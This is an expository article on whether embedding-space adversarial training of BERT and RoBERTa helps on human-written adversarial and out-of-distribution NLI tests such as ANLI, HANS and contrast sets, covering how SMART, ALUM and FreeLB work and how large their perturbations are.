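# Does embedding-space adversarial training help language models on human-written adversarial and out-of-distribution tests?

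## Inference models and the tests built to expose them

In embedding-space adversarial training, a language model is trained on slightly corrupted input. The model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method searches for the small change to those numbers that most harms the model's answer, then adjusts the model to answer well despite the change. From 2019 onwards, several research groups applied the method to the leading models of the time, under names such as FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, and reported higher scores on tests that other researchers had built to fool those models.

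It is unclear whether embedding-space adversarial training helps with difficulties that people create. People who try to make a model fail rewrite sentences, whereas this training makes small numerical changes to embeddings, most of which correspond to no word. Training against those changes may still help with rewritten sentences. Or the method may only be a better way of learning from the same labelled examples, in which case scores should rise on easy and hard tests alike. The gain could also be real but small compared with that from a better pretrained model. The conclusions a score supports depend largely on how the test was made.

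Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use BERT or RoBERTa, which much larger language models have since replaced. The tests have also fallen out of common use. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that the GPT-3 paper was the only release paper for a large language model that reported a score on natural language inference, the task at the centre of most of this work.

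### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the inference task

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern of pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning it. For pretraining, Devlin and colleagues took a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, picked out 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to restore the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. Neither task needs human labels. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small output layer for a particular task and trains the whole network further on labelled examples of it. This needs little computation; Devlin and colleagues put it at an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware, for any result in their paper. Standard fine-tuning uses the labelled examples unchanged, and it is mostly at this stage that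 embedding-space adversarial training is applied.

RoBERTa is BERT with more thorough pretraining. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture of the larger BERT model, dropped the task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and trained for longer, in bigger batches, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of BERT's 16. The two large models are almost the same size (340 million parameters for BERT, 355 million for RoBERTa), so a difference between them reflects pretraining more than scale.

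Researchers most often tried these models on natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the annotator instructions from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so its label is neutral. BERT receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence with a separator between them, and its output layer gives a probability for each label.

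Those instructions produced SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,152 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test items, four more workers each chose a label, and a label counted as correct if at least three of the five people agreed on it. Captions are short and literal, which limits what the corpus can cover. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. The resulting corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. SNLI and MNLI together became the standard fine-tuning data for NLI.

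Both datasets hold back some pairs for testing. Accuracy on these pairs is called in-distribution accuracy because they come from the same source as the training pairs. High in-distribution accuracy can be misleading, because the writers' habits appear in both the training and test pairs. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in an entailment example. A model can exploit such patterns without comparing the two sentences. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it still labelled about 72% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with a third for random guessing. Researchers responded by building tests on which such shortcuts fail.

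### Adversarial NLI

The most direct response was to pay people to write examples the model would misclassify. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected a dataset this way in three rounds, each against a stronger model.

Each round started with a target model that researchers had fine-tuned on existing NLI data. A crowdworker, called the writer, saw a passage that served as the premise and one of the three labels. The writer then tried to compose a hypothesis for which that label was right but the model's answer was wrong. After each attempt, the screen showed the probability the model gave to every label, which helped the writer revise failed attempts. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Once the model got a hypothesis wrong, the writer also explained why it might have done so.

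A writer who has the label wrong can easily seem to fool the model, so other people check the label. Two verifiers label each hypothesis that the model labeled differently from the writer. If both agree with the writer, the item stays. If only one does, a third verifier breaks the tie. If two verifiers agree on a different label, it replaces the writer's. Items with no agreement are discarded.

The researchers then split the data. The development set (for tuning) and the test set contain only items that fooled the target model and whose labels the verifiers confirmed. The training set contains the remaining confirmed items, items whose labels were overruled, and every hypothesis that the model labelled correctly, which nobody verified. The training data are therefore easier and noisier than the test data. Some writers' items go into the test set but never into training. These items form the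 exclusive-annotator subset, which exists because models can learn the writing habits of individual annotators. If a model relies on those habits, its accuracy should drop on writers it has not seen. Finally, the researchers train a new model on the enlarged data and begin the next round.

| Round | Target model | Data behind the target model | Source of premises | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
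| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 |
| 3 | RoBERTa ensemble | as in round 2, plus round 2 itself | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to articles and others | 100,459 | 1,200 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence, here converted to NLI. The "ensemble" was a set of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed. The system picked one of them at each turn so that writers could not learn to exploit the quirks of a single model. The models became harder to fool after round 1. About 18% of all hypotheses in round 1 were confirmed model errors, compared with 8% to 9% in rounds 2 and 3, and the average number of tries per confirmed error rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

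In one example from round 3, the premise is a light news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch during play, tangled with a player, and had to be escorted off while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis states that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The target model answered "neutral". The writer labelled the item entailment because people who chant a name must think they know it, and both verifiers agreed. The writer suspected that the word "believed" had led the model to treat the statement as uncertain. No word in the premise matches "believed" or "knew", so the answer depends on ordinary knowledge about crowds.

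Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert tag all 3,200 development items by the kind of inference they need. Reasoning from facts or plausibility, as in the goose example, is the most common kind in every round, at 58% to 64% of items. Inferences about numbers, dates and ages fell from 41% of items in round 1 to 20% in round 3. This may be because the target models had trained on the earlier rounds and become harder to fool with arithmetic. It may also be because the premises changed, since Nie and colleagues found numerals in 73% of the round 2 premises and only 42% of those in round 3. The labels are good but not perfect, as the expert disagreed with 2% to 3% of them. A few have probably gone out of date. One round 2 hypothesis says that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true of the 1978 film and its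 remake when the hypothesis was written in 2019.

A high ANLI score shows that a model can handle difficulties that motivated people found in BERT and RoBERTa. Those people were not looking for weaknesses in the model now being tested, which matters a good deal when it differs from the models they targeted. The fine-tuning data also matter, because a model trained on ANLI's own training sets has already seen items from the same procedure and largely the same writers, while a model trained only on SNLI and MNLI has not.

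### HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) systematically tests for one suspected shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) noticed that when a hypothesis in MNLI's training data reuses the premise's words, the premise usually entails it. They counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. A model could therefore do well on MNLI by answering "entailment" whenever the words match. The paper defines three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one before.

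The lexical overlap heuristic treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise. It wrongly infers "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer". The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise. It wrongly infers "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced", in which the senator danced. The constituent heuristic further requires the run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. It wrongly infers "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which leaves open whether he slept.

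A program generates the items from templates, filling slots with words from a small vocabulary, such as "judge", "actor" and "banker", chosen so that every combination is plausible. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 sentences from each template, that makes 10,000 items per heuristic and 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often blurred in sentences like these. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%. A model that always follows the heuristics also scores 50%, because it gets every entailment item right and every non-entailment item wrong, so overall accuracy can't distinguish it from a model that guesses. Accuracy on the non-entailment items is more useful, but it has to be read together with accuracy on the entailment items,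 because a model could get every non-entailment item right by never answering "entailment".

The sentences are odd enough that people mislabel some of them. Crowdworkers labeled 76% correctly and three linguists 97%. The crowdworkers made about as many mistakes on one label as on the other, whereas the heuristics would produce more mistakes on one label.

Passing HANS is evidence about these three heuristics and little else. The result also depends on the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentences from the same kinds of template to the MNLI data, and most of their models then did very well on the test. Good results are therefore evidence about a training method only if the fine-tuning data contained no templates like these.

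### Contrast sets

Experts write contrast sets without using a model. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its original authors, to edit existing test items slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. One item is a lukewarm film review from the IMDb collection, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative. The original says that all the director's effort adds up to very little and that the film fails to connect with its audience. The edited version says that the effort comes to fruition and the connection is deep, which changes the label from negative to positive. Much of the wording stays the same, including the praise for the offbeat humour. For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

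Formally, a contrast set for a test item x with label y is a sample of items x′ for which d(x, x′) < ε, where d is some measure of distance between texts and ε is a chosen threshold. Each x′ has its own correct label y′, which typically differs from y. In practice, the experts judge what counts as a small edit instead of computing d. Alongside ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all of its edited versions right. A model that relies on some phrase common to all the versions will give them all the same answer, and so fail when their labels differ.

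Embedding-space adversarial training also works within a small region around each example, but it assumes that the right answer is the same throughout that region. Contrast sets consist mostly of nearby items for which the right answer changes. The two don't directly contradict each other, because the training defines "near" by distance between embeddings, while contrast sets rely on an editor's judgement. Still, it is far from obvious that training a model to keep its answer the same should help on a test where the right answer usually changes.

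The original collection has contrast sets for ten datasets, covering sentiment, reading comprehension, the order of events and other tasks. None of the ten is an NLI dataset, so results on them cannot be compared directly with results on ANLI or HANS. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, human scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited items are not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failure proves that the model has something wrong near those items, but a good result proves much less because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

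### New domains

A domain-shift test uses text from a different subject or genre than the training text, but the examples are not designed to fool the model. MNLI includes such a test. Its training data covers five genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" set covers five others: face-to-face conversation, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission report, academic non-fiction and short articles about language.

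Good accuracy on unfamiliar genres shows that what the model learned is not tied to one kind of text. This evidence is stronger when the new text differs more from the training text, and in MNLI the difference is small. The best baseline model that Williams, Nangia and Bowman trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The same people wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres from similar instructions, so a habit of theirs that helps a model on one set will probably help it on the other. Harder tests of this kind use a different dataset.

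### Which tests are "adversarial"

Papers on embedding-space training often use two other tests. One is Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added to each paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't change the correct answer. They generated these sentences with rules and had crowdworkers fix the grammar. AddSent uses the version that most hurts the tested model's performance, while AddOneSent uses one chosen at random.

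*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) pairs the opening of a video description or how-to article with four possible continuations, only one of which is real. A language model wrote the false ones. A filter based on BERT-Large repeatedly replaced those it could easily distinguish from the real one, and human raters removed any that seemed realistic.

Papers tend to call nearly all of these tests adversarial, which obscures who or what made them difficult. People wrote the hard part of ANLI and of the contrast sets, but only the ANLI writers were working against a model. Gardner and colleagues reject the label for their contrast sets because they use "adversarial" for examples where the model's answer changes and the correct answer stays the same, which is nearly the reverse of what their editors did. HANS was generated from templates; its creators decided in advance which errors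 to look for, and no model's mistakes influenced the choice of sentences. In HellaSwag, one model wrote the wrong answers and another selected them. Adversarial SQuAD falls between these groups because rules generated the content and people corrected the grammar.

Of these tests, HellaSwag least resembles a human attack. In one respect it doesn't test out-of-distribution data either, because its training items went through the same filter as its test items. Zellers and colleagues themselves contrast it with adversarial tests that lie outside the training distribution. If a training method raises the HellaSwag score of a model fine-tuned on HellaSwag, the model has improved at a hard task it trained on, but the score doesn't show how it would fare against a person trying to fool it.

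## How SMART, ALUM and FreeLB train on perturbed word embeddings

BERT takes its embeddings from a table with one vector for each of the 30,522 word pieces in its vocabulary. Each vector has 768 numbers in the base model and 1,024 in the large one. For every piece in the input, the model looks up the vector, adds one vector for the piece's position and another for whether it belongs to the premise or the hypothesis, and passes the sum to the layers above. Pretraining sets the numbers in the table along with the model's other weights.

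Searching for a harmful change is much easier in the word embeddings than in the words themselves. Words are discrete, so a program that attacks a model by changing words has to try out replacements. An embedding vector can change by any amount in any direction, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss (the model's error on an example) with respect to every number in the input vectors. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest.

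Perturbing vectors also avoids having to check whether the correct label has changed. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that automatic word swaps cannot reliably keep the label correct without people to check, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *InfoBERT* from TextFooler, a program that attacks models by substituting near-synonyms. The premise has two girls kneeling on the ground, and the hypothesis has two girls who "stand" around vending machines, which is a contradiction. TextFooler replaced "stand" with "position", which removed the contradiction. The methods described here assume that a small enough change to the vectors preserves the meaning, and therefore the label.

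### The two objectives

The idea comes from work on images, whose pixel values can also change by small amounts. The original objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is the embeddings of an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, f is the model's output probabilities, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The perturbation δ can be anything of size at most ε, and the region of allowed perturbations around x is called a ball, whatever its shape. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average of that loss as small as possible.

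Virtual adversarial training (VAT) keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

min over θ of E[ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The penalty measures the difference between the model's predictions on the perturbed and clean inputs, and α weights the penalty. The label y appears only in the first term.

Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the worst perturbation changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (Real changes would be far smaller.) If entailment is correct, standard fine-tuning trains on a loss of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and the min-max objective trains on −ln 0.6, about 0.51. VAT trains on the 0.36 plus α times the gap between the two predictions. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) measures that gap by adding up (p − q) ln(p/q) over the labels, where p and q are the two probabilities for a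 label. The gap here is about 0.056, and it would be the same if contradiction were correct. It is zero for a model that gives the same wrong prediction throughout the ball, so this term only makes predictions steady near the training examples, and the model learns which label is correct from the ordinary loss.

SMART applied this penalty to fine-tuning. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, then introduced ALUM, which also applies it in pretraining. They found that VAT worked better than the label-based objective, especially with unreliable labels. Pretraining labels are unreliable because each label is the word hidden from the text, and several other words would often fit the gap just as well.

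### One ALUM step

For each batch of examples, ALUM updates the model as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, taking each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10⁻⁵.
2. Run the model on x and on x + δ, and compute the gradient, with respect to δ, of the gap between the two predictions.
3. Multiply this gradient by a step size of 10⁻³ and add it to δ. Then project δ back into the ball by cutting any coordinate larger than 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁵, and likewise on the negative side.
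4. Run the model on the new x + δ. Compute the gradient of the task loss plus α times the gap, this time with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 would bring δ closer to the true worst case, but Liu and colleagues ran them only once per update to save time. They set α to 10 in pretraining, where a heavier penalty helped, and to 1 in fine-tuning.

The random start is necessary because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the gap between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Near that point the gap grows roughly with the square of δ, so the gradient is roughly proportional to δ and therefore tiny. SMART's algorithm deals with this by dividing the gradient by its largest coordinate before taking the step. The step size of 10⁻³ is a hundred times the bound, so after the projection every coordinate whose gradient was more than a few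 per cent of the largest ends up at the bound.

ALUM's published algorithm has no such division, so how far its single step moves δ from the random start depends on how sharply the predictions curve around x. Where they curve gently, the "worst-case" perturbation is little more than noise, and ALUM is hard to distinguish from random perturbation training, which uses the same penalty with random noise instead of the worst-case direction.

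### How the other methods differ

FreeLB uses the min-max objective with the correct labels. The standard way to solve it builds a strong perturbation over several steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and then trains only on the final result. Each of those backward passes could also supply a gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB adds that gradient to a running average on every pass. It then moves δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if it has left the ball. After K passes, it updates the weights once with the average. This has the effect of training on a batch K times larger, made up of differently perturbed copies, which explains the full name, "Free Large-Batch".

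Zhu and colleagues used two or three passes on the nine language-understanding tasks in GLUE, with two on MNLI. Because the algorithm computes the weight gradient before it moves δ, the first pass uses only the random start, and the second uses that start plus one adversarial step. Half of FreeLB's training signal on MNLI therefore comes from random noise. RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout, which switches off a random set of units on every pass, so each pass would attack a slightly different network. To prevent this, FreeLB keeps the same units off for all the passes on a batch, which improved its scores.

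Besides the VAT penalty, SMART uses what Jiang and colleagues call Bregman proximal point optimization. At each iteration, this adds to the objective μ times the average gap between the new model's predictions and those of an earlier one, with μ set to 1. The weights can therefore change a lot if the predictions on the training examples change little. In the experiments, the earlier model's weights are a running average of past weights that favors older ones. The term is meant to stop fine-tuning on a small dataset from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining. ALUM leaves this term out because Liu and colleagues found that it took a lot of computation and was largely unnecessary if they trained with the ordinary loss first and then switched to VAT.

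The VAT penalty treats all changes of prediction alike, but models tend to make some mistakes more often than others. Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, found that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI mislabels entailments and contradictions as neutral more often than it confuses them with each other. Their method, TAT, counts how often the model gives each wrong label for each right one. For every training example, it picks a wrong label at random, weighted by these counts, and adjusts δ to push the prediction towards that label. For an entailment example, the target is usually "neutral" and occasionally "contradiction". The rest is the same as in VAT, including the final penalty on the gap between the clean and perturbed predictions. Unlike the VAT gradient, the TAT gradient does not vanish near δ = 0, because TAT targets a specific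 label.

InfoBERT works mainly by adding two terms to the task loss, both based on mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The first term reduces the mutual information between each word and the model's internal representation of it, on the theory that an attacker can exploit surplus detail about individual words. The second increases the mutual information between the representation of the whole sentence and those of selected words. InfoBERT selects these words by computing the same gradient as FreeLB and ranking the words by its size. It excludes words with the largest gradients because they are too easy to attack, and words with the smallest (often punctuation and words like "the") because they carry too little information. For NLI, Wang and colleagues kept the words between the 50th and 90th percentiles.

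Without FreeLB, InfoBERT uses the gradient only to rank words and never trains on perturbed embeddings. Wang and colleagues ran InfoBERT both this way and with its two terms added to FreeLB. Only the runs with FreeLB are embedding-space adversarial training in the usual sense.

### Training time and ALUM's control run

| Method | Direction of the perturbation | Bound | Inner steps | Training time, relative to standard |
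|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | away from the model's own prediction | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | about 2 times, plus the proximal term |
| ALUM | away from the model's own prediction | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | about 2 times |
| TAT | towards a frequent wrong label | 10⁻⁵ per coordinate | 1 | about 2 times |
| FreeLB | away from the correct label | mostly 0.15 to 0.6 for the whole input | 2 to 3 | about 2 to 3 times |
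| InfoBERT without FreeLB | none | none | 1, for ranking only | a third to a half less than FreeLB |

The figure of about 2 for the single-step methods comes from Pereira and colleagues. They describe FreeLB as significantly slower because it needs two to five steps, but this overstates the difference. With two steps, as on MNLI, FreeLB makes two forward and two backward passes per update, about twice the standard amount and no more than VAT needs.

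Doubling the training time hardly matters in fine-tuning, which is short, but it matters a great deal in pretraining, because a model that trains for longer usually improves anyway. Liu and colleagues allowed for this when they pretrained three BERT-base models from scratch on Wikipedia. The first trained for one million ordinary steps, as in the original BERT. The second, ALUM, also trained for one million steps, but used the VAT penalty in the last 500,000. The third, BERT+, trained for 1.6 million ordinary steps, so that it took roughly as long as ALUM. They then fine-tuned all three in the same standard way, with no perturbation, so any difference between the models came from pretraining.

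The extra training time accounted for part of the improvement. On MNLI's matched set, BERT+ scored 0.5 points higher than the first model, and ALUM scored 1.3 points higher. Comparing ALUM with the first model alone would therefore have overstated the effect of the penalty by more than half.

Given the length of the BERT+ run, ALUM and BERT+ had equal training time only if an ALUM step takes 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues say it takes "approximately 1.5 times longer". If that means 1.5 times as long, the ALUM run took as much time as 1.25 million ordinary steps, and BERT+ trained for longer. The 2.2 ratio fits better with the extra work in each ALUM step, which is two more forward passes and one more backward pass. BERT+ is a fair control at either ratio, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of worst-case perturbations from that of random noise, because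 none of the three models trained with random perturbations.

Liu and colleagues also continued pretraining RoBERTa with the penalty for 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes of text, which took seven days on 32 GPUs. As a control, they continued pretraining without the penalty. This brought no gain, apparently because RoBERTa had already learned what it could from ordinary training on such text.

### The size of the ball

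SMART, ALUM and TAT change each coordinate of a word's vector by at most 10⁻⁵. If all 768 coordinates change by that much, the perturbation has its maximum length of √768 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. In the large models, whose word vectors have 1,024 coordinates, the maximum length is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Word embeddings are much further apart than the perturbation can move them. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how far BERT's word embeddings lie from their three nearest neighbours. The average distance was 0.77 for the hundred most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group. These averages are about 2,800 to 4,700 times the maximum size of the perturbation.

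Averages could hide a few pairs that lie very close together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from every embedding to its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model than BERT-base with the same vocabulary. It measures distance by the single coordinate in which the two embeddings differ most. To fall inside the ball, a neighbour would have to be within 10⁻⁵ by this measure. The closest pair in the vocabulary is 0.030 apart, which is 3,000 times too far, and the median nearest-neighbour distance is 0.106. The figures for BERT-base will differ somewhat but are unlikely to differ by a factor of thousands, so the ball around a word almost certainly contains no other word.

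A somewhat larger ball would not easily reach another word either. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) added random noise to BERT's embeddings and then looked up the nearest real word to each result. With noise of average length 4.4, more than twice the average distance between words, the sentence "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" came back unchanged. At 7.7 it came back as "fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve". Random noise spreads over 768 dimensions, so it moves an embedding only slightly towards any particular word. A perturbation aimed straight at a neighbouring word would have to cover only half the distance to make that word the nearest, but for common words even that is about 1,400 times what the bound allows.

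The calculation above assumes that the code projects perturbations as the published algorithms do. Schneider's *smart pytorch* (2022), an unofficial version of SMART, instead adds the gradient step to the noise and divides the sum by its largest coordinate, so the largest coordinate of each word's perturbation ends up close to 1 rather than below 10⁻⁵. If the gradient contributes little, the perturbation of a 768-dimensional vector has a length of roughly 8, which is several times the distance between neighbouring words. This doesn't establish what code produced the published results, but it shows that two programs called SMART can differ in perturbation size by a factor of tens of thousands, so anyone applying the calculation to a particular experiment should check the code behind it.

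FreeLB allows larger perturbations. It limits the length of the perturbation over the whole input, with all the word vectors joined end to end. Zhu and colleagues set this limit to 0.2 for MNLI and between 0.15 and 0.6 for most other GLUE tasks, and Wang and colleagues used 0.2 or 0.3 when they ran FreeLB on BERT and RoBERTa. For an input of 30 word pieces, 0.2 is more than a hundred times the length of the longest perturbation ALUM could make. Spread evenly, it moves each word by 0.037, about a twentieth of the average distance from a common word to its neighbours. Applied entirely to one word, it would move that word only about a quarter of that distance.

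The upper end of the range, the 0.6 that Zhu and colleagues used for classifying film reviews, is less clear-cut. If the whole perturbation went into one common word, its vector could end up nearer to a neighbour than to where it started, and for some unusually close pairs it may well be able to reach the other word. These comparisons use BERT's spacing, though, and Zhu and colleagues chose their bounds for RoBERTa, whose embeddings may lie closer together or further apart. With that reservation, FreeLB's ball on MNLI probably contains no other word either, except perhaps for a few near-duplicates.

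Within the bounds Zhu and colleagues used, their embedding-based adversary can't replace one word with another, because that would move the vector too far. This undercuts their argument that the adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that works on text because it can make changes no text could produce. The argument would hold if the perturbation could be any size. The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial sentence, which requires that every word's embedding lie within ε of the original, that people still give the same label, and that the model's answer change. With ε at 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, only the original sentence is close enough.

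Human edits usually move the input much farther than these bounds allow. Replacing one word with a near neighbour moves it by about 0.8 to 1.3, which is four to six times FreeLB's bound on MNLI and thousands of times ALUM's limit. HANS swaps the nouns in "The doctors visited the lawyer" to get "The lawyer visited the doctors", which changes the vectors at two positions. If the embeddings of "doctors" and "lawyer" are a distance of 1 apart, the input moves by √2, or seven times FreeLB's bound. Inserting a word near the start of a sentence shifts all the later words by one position. If 20 words shift and the vector at each position changes by a distance of 1.5, the input moves by about 6.7, more than 30 times FreeLB's bound. This distance can't be calculated for ANLI because its writers composed new hypotheses instead of editing existing ones.

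Distance is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares perturbation bounds with the distances between typos, synonyms and antonyms for another kind of model, and warns against reading too much into the result. A word swap changes one position by a large amount, while a perturbation moves every position at once, and many small changes that push the same way can add up. Training against them may also alter how the model responds to inputs far from the ball. Because the training never includes a perturbation as large as a change of wording, any improvement on rewritten sentences must come from an indirect effect like this.

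## The case that this training makes models robust

The designers of these methods expect the indirect effect to come from smoothness. A pretrained model has hundreds of millions of weights, and fine-tuning often supplies only a few thousand labelled examples. The model can fit those examples with a decision boundary (the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another) that passes very close to many of them, so that a small change carries an input across. Jiang and colleagues designed SMART's penalty to keep the model's output nearly constant around each example. In effect, it measures the smallest constant L for which

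gap between f(x + δ) and f(x) ≤ L · ‖δ‖

holds for every perturbation δ in the ball. The smaller L is, the less the prediction can change.

Wang and colleagues connect this with fragile cues. If a small change to one word's vector changes the loss a lot, the model's answer depends heavily on that word, and an attacker who replaces it will probably change the answer. A model that is smooth around its training examples cannot depend so heavily on any one word and has to use more of the sentence. In the goose example from ANLI, the word "believed" should have less effect on such a model's answer.

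Some direct evidence supports parts of this argument. Zhu and colleagues found that the largest rise in loss near an example was smaller after FreeLB than after the standard multi-step method. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced embedding perturbations for text, using a recurrent network that classified film reviews. VAT cut the network's error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, and every adversarial version did better than every version with random noise. They argue that noise barely raises the loss because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. They also report that adversarial training produced better embeddings. In the baseline and noise-trained networks, the ten nearest neighbours of "good" included "bad", which fits the same sentences but means the opposite in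 a review.

Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a way to stabilise the classifier. They did not claim that it made the classifier harder to attack, because a perturbed vector corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside and studied accuracy on ordinary test data. Jiang and colleagues presented SMART mainly as a way to reduce overfitting, and ANLI was their only adversarial test. Robustness became a central claim in 2020, when Liu and colleagues introduced ALUM.

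Too much smoothness can also make a model miss small edits that should change its answer. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured this on MNLI with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with near-synonyms during training. They attacked the models with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and with a single antonym, which usually should. For RoBERTa, SAFER cut the success rate of the synonym attack from 31% to 10% but raised that of the antonym attack from 56% to 67%. The trade-off is not inevitable, since A2T, a more conventional kind of adversarial training with word swaps, cut the synonym attack's success rate to 20% and left the antonym attack's at 57%. Neither method perturbs embeddings. SMART and ALUM perturb them only within balls far too small to contain an antonym, so they may avoid the trade-off altogether.

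### The realistic-text hypothesis

In image classification, adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. With language models, accuracy on ordinary tests tends to rise. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that the earlier work mostly used only labelled data, while ALUM also trains on unlabelled text. The other is that perturbing embeddings may produce inputs close to realistic text, whereas perturbing pixels produces unrealistic images.

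The second idea comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, who worked only with images. They treat realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface almost at a right angle. In their synthetic dataset of letters, the realistic image nearest to an adversarial one was almost always the original. They also made adversarial examples that stay on the surface, by training an image generator and perturbing its input code instead of the pixels. In one such example, a handwritten 8 lost its tail. Training on these realistic examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when training images were few. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made the task harder to learn, and the model needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach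 the same accuracy.

By that measure, ALUM's perturbations look like the usual kind. ALUM has no generator to keep its inputs realistic. The ball around each word almost certainly contains no other word, so the real sentence nearest to a perturbed input is the original. Perturbed inputs stay extremely close to real text only because the perturbations are tiny. In the image experiments, the benefit came from moving along the surface to new realistic examples, which ALUM's perturbations never do. The hypothesis could still hold in a looser sense, for instance if the network treats a slightly shifted vector as a slightly different meaning. Liu and colleagues left the analysis to future work.

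Even if the hypothesis is right, it adds little to the case for robustness. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to realistic perturbations "is essentially generalization", since a realistic image that fools the classifier is just an ordinary error. They also found that more training data made a classifier more accurate but left it about as vulnerable to the usual attacks. The hypothesis would therefore explain why ALUM raises ordinary accuracy, but the gain in robustness would be the same thing as the gain in accuracy.

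### Adversarial SQuAD

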